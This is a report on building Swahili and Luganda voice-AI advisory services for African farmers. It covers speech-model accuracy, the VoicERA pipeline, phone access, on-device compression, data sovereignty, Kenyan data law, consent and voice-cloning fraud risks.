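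Crane's latest model shows how to repeat the process without new recordings. Earlier versions had discarded every training clip longer than 20 seconds because the training software could not fit them. Crane cut these clips into shorter pieces and recovered about 56 hours of Luganda and Shona speech. The word error rate fell from 20.9% to 17.9% in Luganda but rose from 9.1% to 11.9% in English, which is why developers should retest every language the service offers after each round.

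### Mixed speech

Results on mixed speech are much worse. Ashungafac and colleagues tested five systems without extra training. The average word error rate was 38% in Swahili and 81% in Luganda, where even the best system got 44% of words wrong. These figures may be optimistic for a phone line, because the team told each system the main language of every clip.

Luganda had one of the lowest median character error rates on PazaBench, whose recordings don't deliberately include language mixing. But one of Meta's large Omnilingual models, from the family that leads that benchmark, got 85% of words wrong in the mixed-language Luganda clips. The PazaBench result is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would understand callers to a service in Kampala.

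The best system overall, Sahara V2.5, had an average word error rate of 36%, against 60% for the previous version. This suggests better training can reduce errors a lot. But Sahara is a product of Intron, the company where all three researchers work, and they haven't released the spelling rules they used to score each language. An outside test would make the result more convincing.

Another approach is to translate speech without transcribing it first. In *Sauti Halisi*, O'Brian (2026) trained a model to turn informal Swahili speech, including the urban slang Sheng, directly into English text, and found that it handled slang and mixed speech better than systems that transcribe before translating. The drawback for a farm service is that staff would have no Swahili transcript to check when a farmer complains about an answer.

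### The partnership's own models

The Kenyan company MsingiAI built its Swahili speech recogniser, Sauti ("voice"), by further adapting Paza, a version of OpenAI's Whisper that Microsoft had adapted to six languages. The Paza version has about 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The model card for MsingiAI's *sauti-asr* lists four public training collections with permissive licences and mentions restricted internal sources without naming them. Its text gives no licence for the model itself. Sauti had a word error rate of 13.7% and a character error rate of 3.9% on 500 clips of Kenyan Swahili. That is about three wrong words in a typical clip of 21 words. MsingiAI warns that Sauti is weaker on mixed Swahili and English, and that names and numbers "remain difficult" (the error in the fertiliser example was in the numbers).

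The developers present Sauti as suitable for research and for evaluating products. In its model card for the underlying model, which FriendliAI reproduces, Microsoft advises against commercial or real-world use without further testing. MsingiAI has done some of that testing, but 500 clips are too few to establish how the model would handle speech from thousands of farmers.

MsingiAI has also built a speech synthesis model. *Sauti TTS V2* describes an existing voice model that the company fine-tuned on Google's studio recordings of Swahili and released under the permissive MIT licence. To measure clarity, the company had speech recognition software transcribe 48 spoken sentences. A recogniser fine-tuned for Swahili got 14% of words wrong, while the standard Whisper got 39% wrong on the same audio. Because the result depends heavily on the recogniser, it would be worth asking some Kenyans whether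 they understand the voice.

Crane's recogniser is slightly smaller, at about 600 million parameters, and covers Luganda, Shona, Swahili and English. Crane trained it on about 32 hours of Luganda and 9 hours of Swahili. Its word error rates are 17.9% in Luganda and 22.3% in Swahili, but Crane tested it on only 50 clips per language and calls the results "directional". An AI judge gave the Luganda transcripts an average of 4.95 out of 5 for preserving meaning. This is encouraging, but individual transcripts could still contain serious errors, such as a wrong pesticide dose.

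The model card doesn't quite match what the AI Hub for Sustainable Development announced in May. The Hub described Crane's voice software as MIT-licensed and its Luganda models as trained on Leonardo. This recogniser is under Nvidia's open model licence, and Crane trained it on a single Nvidia L40, a different processor from Leonardo's. It is probably not the model that ran on stage. Anyone reusing Crane's work would need to check the licence of the particular model, not just the press release.

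### Is Sauti the best Swahili system?

The Hub's release describes the Sauti models in one place as "recognized as the best-published" Swahili speech recognition and synthesis in the world, but elsewhere as "among the best-published". It doesn't identify who recognised them or on what test.

The weaker claim is plausible for speech recognition. Sauti's score is good for a public Swahili model and much better than Crane's Swahili score. But FiniFlow Labs' *SAUTI*, an unrelated system with the same name, has a slightly lower word error rate of 13.5%. Each developer used its own test, so neither comparison alone shows which model is better.

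The PazaBench paper compares 52 models, but Sauti is not among them, so the claim that it is the best in the world is unsupported. MsingiAI could largely settle the question by testing Sauti and its competitors on the same recordings, preferably including farmers, numbers and mixed speech. The 48-sentence test of the synthesis model does not include any competitors.

### A much larger language partnership

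In September 2026, 60 organisations announced a five-year goal much larger in scale than the trilateral partnership. They want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages current AI models serve poorly to be able to use AI in their own language and voice. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) sets out four areas of work: open language data, honest measurement of progress, usable tools, and safe deployment with consent and privacy.

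EkStep, Crane, Microsoft, Digital Green and Sunbird signed. Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, also signed, which gives the Indian state a more direct role here than in the New Delhi letter. MsingiAI, the AI Hub, UNDP and the governments of Italy and Kenya are not listed as signatories.

The two efforts could help each other. The partnership needs recordings in languages that no start-up has covered, and the larger group plans to build a shared supply under open licences. The partnership could contribute what it learns from real callers, which most speech collections lack. The group also plans common benchmarks, which would make claims like the one about Sauti easier to check. But in September its members had not yet agreed how to organise or govern the work, and they expected to spend the following year doing so. If the partners mean to launch in 2026, they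 can't wait for the group before building the first 15 use cases.

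## Running a voice service where connections are poor

A voice service has to answer quickly over a bad phone line, with facts that are correct that day. Several pieces of software handle each question in turn, and any of them can add a delay or a mistake.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a farmer near Bungoma calls to ask today's price of beans: *Bei ya maharagwe Bungoma leo ni ngapi?* On a service built with VoicERA, her question would go through six steps:

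1. A telephony provider connects her call to the voice server, the program that runs the conversation.
2. Speech recognition turns her words into text.
3. The service looks up local facts, in this case the bean price in Bungoma.
4. A language model uses the question and the price to write an answer in Swahili.
5. Speech synthesis turns the answer into sound.
6. The voice server plays the sound down the line, and the system stores a recording of the call.

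Most of this sequence comes from VoiceERA's *System Architecture Overview*, which spells the name with an extra "e". Voice AI Space's *voicera_mono_repository*, a directory entry for the code, describes the look-up as a search through PDF documents. That suits planting guides, but for prices that change daily, the service needs a connection to a table that someone keeps current.

Delay begins before the software processes anything, because the system first has to detect that the farmer has finished speaking, usually by waiting for a short silence. A wait that is too short interrupts callers who pause to think, and one that is too long makes them wonder whether the line has gone dead.

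The later steps can overlap. If the language model needs two seconds to write four sentences, speech synthesis can start on the first sentence after half a second, while the model is still writing the rest. Pipecat, the framework VoicERA runs on, gives a typical response time of 500 to 800 milliseconds with this method, though that probably assumes good connections. However, the caller hears the start of an answer before the end has been checked. For a pesticide dose, a slower answer that the system has checked in full would be safer.

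Distance adds more delay. If a service in Nairobi used three overseas companies for speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis, and each round trip took 150 milliseconds, the caller would wait almost half a second longer. Running all three models in one place would avoid most of this delay.

The phone line also removes some of the sound. Traditional phone calls carry 8,000 samples of sound per second, while VoicERA's example settings use 16,000. Software can convert one to the other but can't restore the missing high frequencies, which help distinguish "s" from "f". A team should therefore test its speech model on recordings of real phone calls as well as clean audio.

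### How an early mistake carries forward

If speech recognition transcribes a farmer's *maharagwe* (beans) as *mahindi* (maize), she will hear the price of maize, with no hint of an error, even if every later stage works perfectly.

The sample code in VoiceERA's *Voice Server Service* would not catch a wrong transcript, because it responds only when a stage stops working and a wrong transcript produces no error. If speech recognition fails, the system asks the caller to repeat the question, and if speech synthesis fails, it ends the call.

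Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose recognition, look-up, language model and synthesis are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The whole service would then be right about 81% of the time, and a farmer who asked 20 questions a year would get about four wrong answers. Real errors may not be independent, so the service's accuracy could range from 80%, if no two errors fell on the same call, to 95%, if they all fell on the same noisy calls. Each stage would need to be right about 98.7% of the time for the whole service to reach 95% with independent errors.

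Including the crop and the place in every answer helps farmers notice misunderstandings and adds little airtime. A farmer who hears "maize in Bungoma" when she asked about something else will know that the system misunderstood her, but she may not notice if she hears only a number. Reading the whole question back is safer but uses more airtime, so it makes most sense for risky subjects such as pesticides.

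### What VoicERA connects

VoicERA uses Pipecat, which is also open source, to move sound and text between the models in small packages called frames. For example, a speech recogniser turns frames of sound into frames of text, which a language model uses to produce an answer. Because the connections are standard, a team can replace a Hindi recogniser with a Swahili one by writing a small adapter, without changing the rest of the system.

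VoicERA adds phone connections to Pipecat, along with a dashboard for setting up and monitoring services and storage for recordings and transcripts. Developers can test a service in a web browser before they pay for a phone number. Voice AI Space lists built-in connections to two telephony providers, Plivo and Vobiz, so a Kenyan team might have to write its own connection to a Kenyan phone company. The team would also need its own speech models, since the local models that come with VoicERA cover Indian languages and English.

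VoicERA's sample settings use three outside services: Deepgram for speech recognition, OpenAI's GPT-4 for answers and Cartesia for speech synthesis. Although VoicERA is open source, a system with these settings would stop working whenever its internet connection failed. The documentation also explains how to run models on local machines, which would be better for a county with unreliable connections. The documentation is dated January 2026, so later versions may have different settings.

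According to Voice AI Space, the code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it as long as they keep the licence notice. The licence doesn't cover the outside services, which set their own prices and terms.

### VoicERA in India

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched VoicERA at the New Delhi summit. News On AIR's *MeitY launches VoicERA at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported the launch on 18 February, probably the same day the partners signed their letter. VoicERA runs on Bhashini, the government's language platform, and adds live conversations and phone calls to its existing translation and speech tools. Digital India's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) names EkStep, the Centre for Open Societal Systems, IIIT Bengaluru and the research laboratory AI4Bharat as the ministry's collaborators.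 The Indian state is therefore closely involved with the software, even though a foundation signed the letter.

It is harder to tell how widely Indians use VoicERA itself. Construction World's *VoicERA Launched On BHASHINI National Infrastructure* (2026) reported at the launch that government departments were expected to quickly add services, including ones for farm advice and complaints. In November, IANS's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026) described doctors dictating notes through Bhashini's speech tools but did not mention VoicERA.

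EkStep Foundation counts more than 25 public voice services in India but doesn't specify which use VoicERA. Maharashtra's farm service opened nine months before the VoicERA launch, so it can't have started on the released version. In another EkStep programme, 20 organisations used AI to hold 7.4 million minutes of phone conversations with about 5 million people in early 2026, an average of a minute and a half per person. This is good evidence that voice AI can handle many calls. But the Indian company Sarvam supplied the technology, and the systems mostly asked people set questions, which is easier than answering whatever a farmer wants to know.

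EkStep also puts the full cost of a voice service at under one rupee (a little over one US cent) a minute. The hypothetical Kenyan advice line in the section on computing power would cost about 3.75 cents a minute for processors and phone calls. India's scale and phone prices may explain some of the gap. One of EkStep's programmes offered the low price for only 100 days, so companies may not be able to sustain it.

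### Who has a phone, and what kind?

Poor coverage is no longer the main reason Africans are offline. Mobile broadband reaches 92% of the continent's people, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own devices, according to *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026) by GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Another 64% live within coverage but don't. GSMA blames the cost of devices, limited digital skills and a lack of useful local services. A good voice service could help with the last two problems, but not with the cost of devices.

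Mobile internet use in sub-Saharan Africa is 25%, according to Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline?*, which cites GSMA's 2025 report. Baburajan (2026), in *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026*, reports 22% for Eastern Africa, the lowest of any African region except Central Africa. Smartphone ownership is also low, at 24% of Africa's population in 2024 compared with 56% worldwide, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. These percentages appear to cover the whole population, including children, so they would be higher for adults.

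Kenya is better connected than most of the region. 4G reached 97.3% of its people by June 2025, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Mobile, Internet, and Tech Services Surge in Kenya As Digital Shift Accelerates*. The regulator's *Third Quarter Sector Statistics Report for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) lists 50.2 million smartphones and 28.5 million simpler phones in March 2026, in a country of 53.3 million people. The regulator counts devices, and there are about 148 phones for every 100 people. Many people must have more than one phone or appear in the count twice, so these figures don't show that 94% of Kenyans own a smartphone.

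Price is the main obstacle to owning a smartphone. A 4G phone costs about 26% of average monthly GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa, according to TechAfrica News (2026). The North Africa Post reports that a basic smartphone can cost the region's poorest people up to 87% of a month's income. Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, has sold more than 2 million smartphones on credit since 2020, with payments starting at 20 shillings (about 15 US cents) a day. A year of payments at that rate comes to about $55, nearly 15 times what the hypothetical advice line would cost per farmer each year.

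Rural women are especially likely to be offline. ITWeb reports that the gap between men's and women's use of mobile internet is 34% in rural sub-Saharan Africa and 21% in its cities. A service that needs a smartphone could easily miss women growing maize near Bungoma, even if it reaches men in town.

### Calls, menus, WhatsApp and offline apps

The partners are considering four ways to reach people: an ordinary call, USSD, WhatsApp and a model stored on the phone. USSD, which many Kenyans know from mobile money, is a system of text menus that people open by dialling a short code.

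| Channel | Phone and connection | Cost to the user | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | Any phone, with a steady signal | Airtime, unless the service pays | People without a phone or a signal, and many deaf people |
| USSD | Any phone, with a signal for a minute or two | Nothing or a small charge, depending on who pays | People who can't read the menu |
| WhatsApp | Usually a smartphone, with internet at least now and then | Mobile data | Most people in Eastern Africa |
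| Model on the phone | A smartphone with enough memory, with internet for updates | The phone, the download and battery power | Anyone with a basic or older phone |

An ordinary phone call is the best default for most farmers. It works on any phone and lets people speak freely, and Kenyans already make a lot of calls. In the first three months of 2026, they spent 32.3 billion minutes on domestic mobile calls, or about 200 minutes per person each month. At the two cents a minute assumed earlier, a three-minute call would cost six cents, which the service could pay by offering a free number or calling the farmer back. However, if a weak signal cuts the call off halfway, the answer may be lost.

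USSD is cheaper to run than a voice service and suits questions with a few possible answers, such as the price of one of ten crops. It can't carry sound, and each screen holds fewer than 200 characters. A farmer whose maize leaves have spots would struggle to describe them by choosing from a menu.

WhatsApp handles interruptions better than a phone call. A farmer can record a question in the field, and the phone sends it when it reconnects. She can also send a photograph of the leaves and replay the answer. But only 22% of people in Eastern Africa use mobile internet, and Mwanaspoti's *How smartphones are driving Kenya’s digital economy* reports that 98.2% of Kenyan internet users go online by smartphone, so in practice a WhatsApp service is for smartphone owners.

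A model stored on the phone works without a signal, but it probably reaches the fewest people directly. In Eastern Africa, about 45% of mobile internet users have a 4G or 5G smartphone, according to Baburajan. That is about 10% of the population, and some of those phones will have too little memory to run the model. The share would be higher if it included people who own a smartphone but never go online.

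Many people don't have a phone to make even an ordinary call. About 70% of Africans who live within coverage but don't use mobile internet have no mobile device. They make up about 45% of the continent's population, presumably including many children. Many of the adults can borrow a phone. A service could also give extension officers or shopkeepers the offline version and let neighbours use it. One suitable phone could then serve a village, although some people may not want to discuss debts or illness on a shopkeeper's phone.

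### Fitting the models on a phone

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each of its numbers with fewer bits. A model with one billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per number, and 0.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

The saving comes from rounding. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, but 4 bits can represent only 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the software has to store 0.34 as 0.3. Developers reduce the rounding error by giving each small group of numbers its own step size. Storing the step sizes takes a little extra space. If every 32 numbers share one 16-bit step size, the model takes up about 0.56 gigabytes instead of 0.5.

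A voice service needs room for three models. Below, the speech recogniser is assumed to have 800 million parameters, the size of the model on which Kenya's Sauti recogniser is based. The other two sizes are hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.8 billion | 1.6 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Language model | 1 billion | 2.0 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Speech synthesis | 0.3 billion | 0.6 GB | 0.15 GB |
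| Total | 2.1 billion | 4.2 GB | 1.05 GB |

The phone also needs memory for its operating system and for the conversation itself. A phone with 2 gigabytes of memory would probably struggle to run even the 4-bit versions, and 4 gigabytes looks like a sensible minimum. The phone could load one model at a time to save memory, but the farmer would wait longer. A slow processor could take many seconds to write an answer and would drain the battery. Baburajan reports that memory costs rose 90% in the second quarter of 2026, which may make suitable phones more expensive.

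Compressing a model can also make it less accurate. Models usually lose little accuracy at 8 bits. At 4 bits, large models often still do well, but small models tend to lose more, and only small models fit on a cheap phone. *Toward Low-Latency End-to-End Voice Agents for Telecommunications* (Ethiraj, David and colleagues, 2025) describes a working voice service for phone companies that uses a 4-bit language model. But a good result in English doesn't guarantee one in Luganda, because a model trained on less data in a language may be less accurate in it even before compression.

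The AI Hub for Sustainable Development's announcement included no accuracy figures for the compressed models. MsingiAI, the company behind Sauti, could measure the loss in accuracy with little effort by running its 500 test clips through the full and compressed versions on the same phone. Other teams would find the results useful. For example, GSMA's *ToumAI* describes a January 2026 grant to a company that is compressing language models to run offline on budget smartphones in rural Morocco.

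### Fresh prices without a connection

An offline model can give advice on storing beans, but current prices and forecasts have to come from the network. The phone has to download them when it has a connection and save them for later. This doesn't take much data. A table of prices for 20 crops in 50 markets has 1,000 entries and would probably fit in less than 100 kilobytes. A text message could carry a few local prices to a phone that has a voice signal but no internet.

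The app should then take the price from the stored table and use the language model only to put it into a sentence. If the model supplied the price from its training, it might invent one. The answer should also include the date, as in "beans sold for this much on Tuesday".

Each kind of information needs its own expiry date. Advice on spacing maize plants may stay good for years, while a rain forecast is nearly useless after a week. When a forecast has expired, the app should tell the farmer that no current one is available. Withdrawn pesticides are harder to handle, because the app could keep recommending them on a phone that hasn't connected for two months. The app could stop giving pesticide doses if it hasn't updated within a set number of days.

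### The demonstration at GITEX Kenya

The partners gave their demonstration on 20 May 2026 at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre in Nairobi. AI Everything Kenya's *Africa’s AI future moves from vision to infrastructure* (2026) describes 20 May as the second day of the event.

The AI Hub reported that voice AI ran entirely on a device, without internet, in Swahili and Luganda. The Swahili version combined the Sauti speech models, Crane's Swahili-Gemma language model and VoicERA. For Luganda, the AI Hub mentioned Crane's speech models but did not say which language model, if any, wrote the answers. The examples covered market prices, farm advice and financial services.

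Crane also demonstrated Luganda voice cloning, which copies a person's voice from a short recording. This could give a service a familiar local voice. It could also help a fraudster imitate a customer, so a bank shouldn't treat a caller's voice as proof of identity.

The announcement does not specify the device, the size of the models or how long the answers took. According to its documentation, VoicERA consists of several server programs and a database, which would be hard to fit on a phone. The AI Hub writes that VoicERA ran on "African edge hardware", which could mean a laptop or a small server near the stage. The partners may have shown two setups, one on a phone and one on a larger machine. A small server in a county office could still be useful, but it would not help a farmer out of its range.

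The demonstration is good evidence that software from three organisations in three countries can work together in Swahili. It also suggests that at least part of that software can run without the internet, which many voice services can't do.

A demonstration is weak evidence of how well the service works in everyday use. A presenter with a good microphone may speak more clearly than a farmer beside a diesel pump, and can avoid questions that confuse the system. The partners could test everyday conditions by replaying the same farmers' questions with and without recorded market noise, and on three or four of the cheapest phones that people in western Kenya buy.

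A demonstration with one speaker also can't show what happens when many people call at once. This matters a lot for a phone line but little for models stored on phones, because each phone does its own work. VoicERA's sample settings allow 100 connections per voice server, which would cover the 57 simultaneous callers expected at the hypothetical line's busiest time. An armyworm outbreak could bring several times as many callers, so the partners would need to simulate such a rush before the planting season.

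The most important thing still untested is whether the service's advice is correct. An audience can hear that an answer is fluent but usually can't judge whether the pesticide dose is right. Crop scientists could check this by writing a few hundred questions with approved answers, having farmers ask them aloud in their own words, and marking the service's replies. They should mark the spoken reply instead of the text on the screen, because a farmer with a basic phone will only hear the answer.

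## Keeping control of data, models and machines

The partners promised Africa "sovereign" AI without explaining what an African government would control. In New Delhi, Brazil's Esther Dweck described three levels of control, over data, operation and technology, which can be used to check the promise. A Kenyan county running a maize advice line could ask whether it knows where its farmers' recordings are, whether it could keep the line open if a supplier left, and whether anyone in Kenya understands the software well enough to change it.

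The partnership's control is strongest in operation, because most of its software consists of files that a team can copy and keep. It has published very little about where it stores recordings. On technology, Kenyan and Ugandan engineers can adapt the models but probably couldn't rebuild the American models they are built on.

Full independence would be an unreasonable standard. Dweck told the summit that "maybe only two countries in the world" have complete digital sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Brazil is moving government data onto clouds run by two state-owned companies, and uses its purchasing power to press suppliers for guarantees against sudden interruptions. A Kenyan county has far less purchasing power, but it can demand the same guarantees in a contract. A reasonable minimum is for the county to be able to replace any one supplier before farmers lose a season's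 advice.

### What each supplier could take away

| Layer | Where the data lies | Who could stop it | Who can change it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Wherever the collector keeps them | The speaker, or whoever holds the only copy | Anyone with a copy can correct the transcripts | Open speech collections, or months of new recording |
| Base language model (Swahili-Gemma) | On the machine that runs it | Google, if a user breaches its terms | Crane can retrain it, but only Google could rebuild the original | Another small open model, retrained in Swahili |
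| Speech models (Sauti and Crane's) | On the machine that runs them | The developers could withhold updates; licences vary | MsingiAI and Crane, starting from American models | Meta's multilingual models, after retraining |
| VoicERA | On the server that stores the calls | Nobody, once a team has its own copy | Any competent software team | Pipecat, with new phone connections |
| Leonardo | In Bologna during training | Cineca, when a grant ends | Cineca | Rented processors |
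| Nvidia processors | In the computer that contains them | Nvidia or the US government could block new purchases | Nvidia | Rival chips, after changes to the software |
| Hosting | In the host's data centre | The host | The host | A second host, or a county server |
| Phones | On the handset, if the service works offline | Google could remove the app from its store | The phone's maker and Google | An ordinary call to a server |

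Crane AI Labs released Swahili-Gemma under Google's own terms, not the MIT licence that covers its voice software. Crane's *swahili-gemma-1b* describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 1B. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development mentioned the model alongside the voice software in its May release, so readers could easily assume that the same licence covers both.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* let people use, modify and share the model, and Google claims no rights in the answers the model generates. But if a user breaches the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy, including modified versions. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", and disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. Google probably couldn't reach a copy on an offline phone, but a county government would still have to comply,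 since it can hardly run a public service on software it has no right to use.

The risk is modest for a county that follows the terms. But the terms are awkward for a phone line, because they count a hosted service as distribution and require distributors to give recipients a copy of the agreement. It is unclear whether a farmer who only hears an answer is a recipient, so the county should ask a lawyer before the launch.

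Switching from Gemma to another model would also take some care, because Gemma's terms extend to models that developers train on its output to make them perform similarly. If Crane used Swahili-Gemma's answers to train a replacement, the replacement could fall under the same terms. Crane could instead start from its original training material, which Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes as computer-generated text that local language experts checked and corrected. Crane would first need to confirm which model generated that text. The newer Gemma 4 has a separate licence, which might suit the partners better.

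Processors are the hardest layer to replace, but a host would have some years to adapt if Nvidia stopped selling to Kenya, because the processors it already owns would keep working. Hosting can fail overnight, but the county can move to another host fairly easily if it has its own copies of everything.

African models may be hosted outside Africa. Crane Voice Studio's *African voices, made real* offers speech tools built on Crane's own models, but the site's address suggests that it runs on Microsoft's cloud in the eastern United States. The address doesn't prove that users' audio goes there, but a Luganda speaker who uploads a recording should be able to find out where it is sent.

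### What Kenyan law requires

Kenya's main law on personal data, the Data Protection Act of 2019, allows an organisation to send such data abroad if it can show the data commissioner that it has appropriate safeguards or that the destination has comparable laws. The Act also permits some transfers that are necessary, for example to carry out a contract. The government can require certain kinds of processing to take place on servers in Kenya when it sees a strategic interest.

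The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which an organisation may process abroad only with the person's consent and confirmed safeguards. The Act's definition of sensitive data includes ethnic origin and biometric data, and its definition of biometric data mentions voice recognition. A recording of a question about maize may not be biometric until someone uses it to identify or copy the speaker. But a recording in Lubukusu strongly suggests the speaker's ethnic origin, so a careful team would treat all its recordings as sensitive.

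Kenya has no separate AI law and is unlikely to have one soon. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would have created a commissioner with powers to register and audit AI systems, and set fines of up to 5 million shillings (nearly $40,000) or a share of turnover. In October, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Senate's technology committee thought the penalties and compliance duties would drive local developers away. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill.

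This spares a small company like MsingiAI a cost it might not have been able to afford. It also means no AI commissioner will audit a voice service before farmers rely on it, so the partners would have to arrange an outside audit themselves.

Kenya's courts can suspend data sharing even without an AI law. In December 2025, Kenya signed a $1.6 billion health agreement with the United States that included data sharing. An earlier draft would have given American agencies access to the national health database. The Consumer Federation of Kenya sued, and the High Court suspended the data-sharing parts pending a constitutional review (Vota, 2026, *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*). The New Delhi letter is much smaller and non-binding, but its partners should expect similar scrutiny if they move health recordings abroad.

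### The data talks with the EU

On 16 November 2026, the EU and Kenya announced that they had finished two years of technical talks on "data adequacy". An adequacy decision is a formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to go there without extra safeguards. Each side plans to make this finding about the other. Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, and Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's outgoing data commissioner, presented this as the first such arrangement between the EU and an African country (*Joint press statement*, 2026).

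The arrangement is not yet in force. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) notes that each side must still formally adopt its decision. On 24 November, the European Commission said both would now begin that process. Until they finish, a Kenyan team sending recordings to Italy must rely on the existing rules.

Adopting the adequacy decision would reduce the paperwork for sending recordings to Leonardo in Bologna and back. The partnership's other transfers, such as Kenyan recordings sent to Crane in Uganda or EkStep in India, would still need their own legal basis. The decision would also cover only data protection, so it wouldn't determine who owns a recording or who earns money from it.

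### A farmer's recording in Bologna

No public document shows that the partners have sent a Kenyan farmer's recording to Bologna. The clearest record of their work there concerns Crane's Luganda speech synthesis. But they plan to keep training in Europe, so it is worth considering what would happen if they sent such a recording.

Suppose a farmer near Bungoma calls the advice line about armyworm, speaking Swahili with some Lubukusu. VoicERA stores the call, and MsingiAI wants to use it, along with thousands of others, to improve its speech recogniser on Leonardo. Because the farmer called for advice and not to help train a model, the service should ask her permission aloud, in words she understands, and answer her question even if she refuses. It should ask on every call, because neighbours may share the phone.

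MsingiAI should remove her name and number before sending the recording to Cineca. Her voice could still identify her, so the recording remains personal data, and EU law would also apply to Cineca's handling of it in Italy. MsingiAI would need a contract that lets Cineca use the recording only for the training job and sets a date for deleting it. The finished model then returns to Nairobi, and once Cineca has deleted its copy, her recording should exist only in Kenya again.

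If the farmer changes her mind, MsingiAI can delete her recording, but the model has already learned from it. Her influence on the model would be tiny. The average speaker in the AfriVoices-KE collection, for example, contributed only about 0.02% of the recordings. Retraining the model after each withdrawal would be expensive and would change little. A workable rule is to leave her recording out of the model's next version, provided the service explained this before she agreed.

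MsingiAI could also avoid the transfer altogether by training in Kenya. The longest of the Microsoft laboratory's training runs for a single language would take one processor less than nine days and cost about $400 at the hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour. Fifty such runs would cost about $21,000. The team would need to find a suitable processor in Kenya, and a local one might be slower or more expensive. Still, the case for sending farmers' calls to Bologna is weak if the job is only to adapt a speech recogniser, though it is stronger for bigger models that need many processors at once.

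### Who owns a recorded voice?

Consent lets a team use a recording but does not make the speaker its owner. The Data Protection Act gives her rights over her personal data, such as the right to see it and ask for corrections. Copyright in a recording usually belongs to whoever arranged for it to be made. The partners promised "data ownership" in February, which could have meant ownership by farmers, companies, counties or states. These groups would often disagree about selling the data.

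The five documents that the AI Hub announced in May don't appear to fill the gap. They are templates for farm and financial services, a guide to African users' needs, a training guide for Leonardo, an account of moving models to African computers, and instructions for connecting speech models to VoicERA. The templates may touch on local rules, but none of the five is mainly about consent or ownership. A sample consent script and a standard data agreement would be easy to add.

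A one-off payment to speakers, as in the AfriVoices-KE project, is simple and certain. A share of later earnings sounds fairer, but the sums would be very small. If a model built from recordings of that project's 4,777 speakers earned $100,000 a year and the developer passed on a tenth, each speaker would get about $2 a year, which could be less than the cost of administering the payment.

Under community ownership, the same $10,000 a year could be better spent on recordings in a neglected dialect, or on a few months of an extension officer's time. But it is difficult to decide who speaks for the community. A farmers' cooperative has members and holds elections, while Swahili speakers are spread across several countries and have no committee to represent them.

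Open collections avoid these negotiations by letting almost anyone use the data. AI for Good's *Creating community driven datasets* describes work by the Mozilla Foundation and the German-backed FAIR Forward initiative to crowdsource recordings with speakers of Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Luganda. WAXAL, a collection from Google and African research institutions, covers 21 languages, including Luganda, according to Expression Africa's *Google introduces WAXAL dataset for African language AI development*.

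Such collections make the partnership less dependent on any one supplier of recordings. But a large American company, with far more computing power than a start-up in Kampala, can use the same data and sell the result back to Ugandans.

African researchers have designed licences to deal with this imbalance. The Nwulite Obodo licence, from legal researchers at the University of Pretoria and their partners, sets easier terms for users in developing countries than for others, who are expected to share benefits. The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its collaborators, directs money from commercial use into further data collection. Under terms like Nwulite Obodo's, EkStep might use a Kenyan collection freely, while an Italian company might have to negotiate.

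These licences have drawbacks. A developer may struggle to combine data under several sets of rules, and an African start-up with a foreign owner may not know which terms apply. It is also hard to prove that a distant company trained on a particular collection. A mixed approach looks sensible for the partnership. Recordings of prepared sentences could be open to everyone, while real calls from farmers could stay under local control with stricter terms.

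Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that a new African council will advise governments on subjects including data ownership and local languages.

### Copying a voice from a short sample

A fraudster could take a short clip from a WhatsApp voice note, copy a son's voice with a cloning model like the one Crane demonstrated in May, and call his mother to ask for an urgent mobile-money payment.

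A voice service can add to this danger. If it stores recordings beside phone numbers, a leak would give criminals voices to copy and people to call. A service that discusses loans in a friendly synthetic voice may also make farmers more willing to trust other synthetic voices that mention money. The operator can reduce both risks by keeping numbers in a separate database, deleting recordings it doesn't need, and telling callers repeatedly that it will never ask for a PIN.

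Crane Voice Studio uses Meta's AudioSeal software to add a watermark, a hidden signal in the sound, to everything it generates. Anyone can then check whether a recording came from the studio. This can help an investigator after a fraudulent call, but it won't help the person receiving the call recognise the fake voice at the time. A criminal can also use another cloning program that adds no watermark. The site describes cloning as "Consent-first, coming next", which suggests that Crane plans to require permission. It doesn't explain how Crane would check that the voice belongs to the person who agrees. One simple check would be to ask the speaker to read a new, random sentence.

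The shelved AI bill would have made harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Fraud is still illegal without the bill. A Kenyan government technical committee has also proposed a national framework against AI-enabled threats, including deepfakes, as Whitehead (2026) reported in December in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*.

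### Is sovereign AI a sales pitch?

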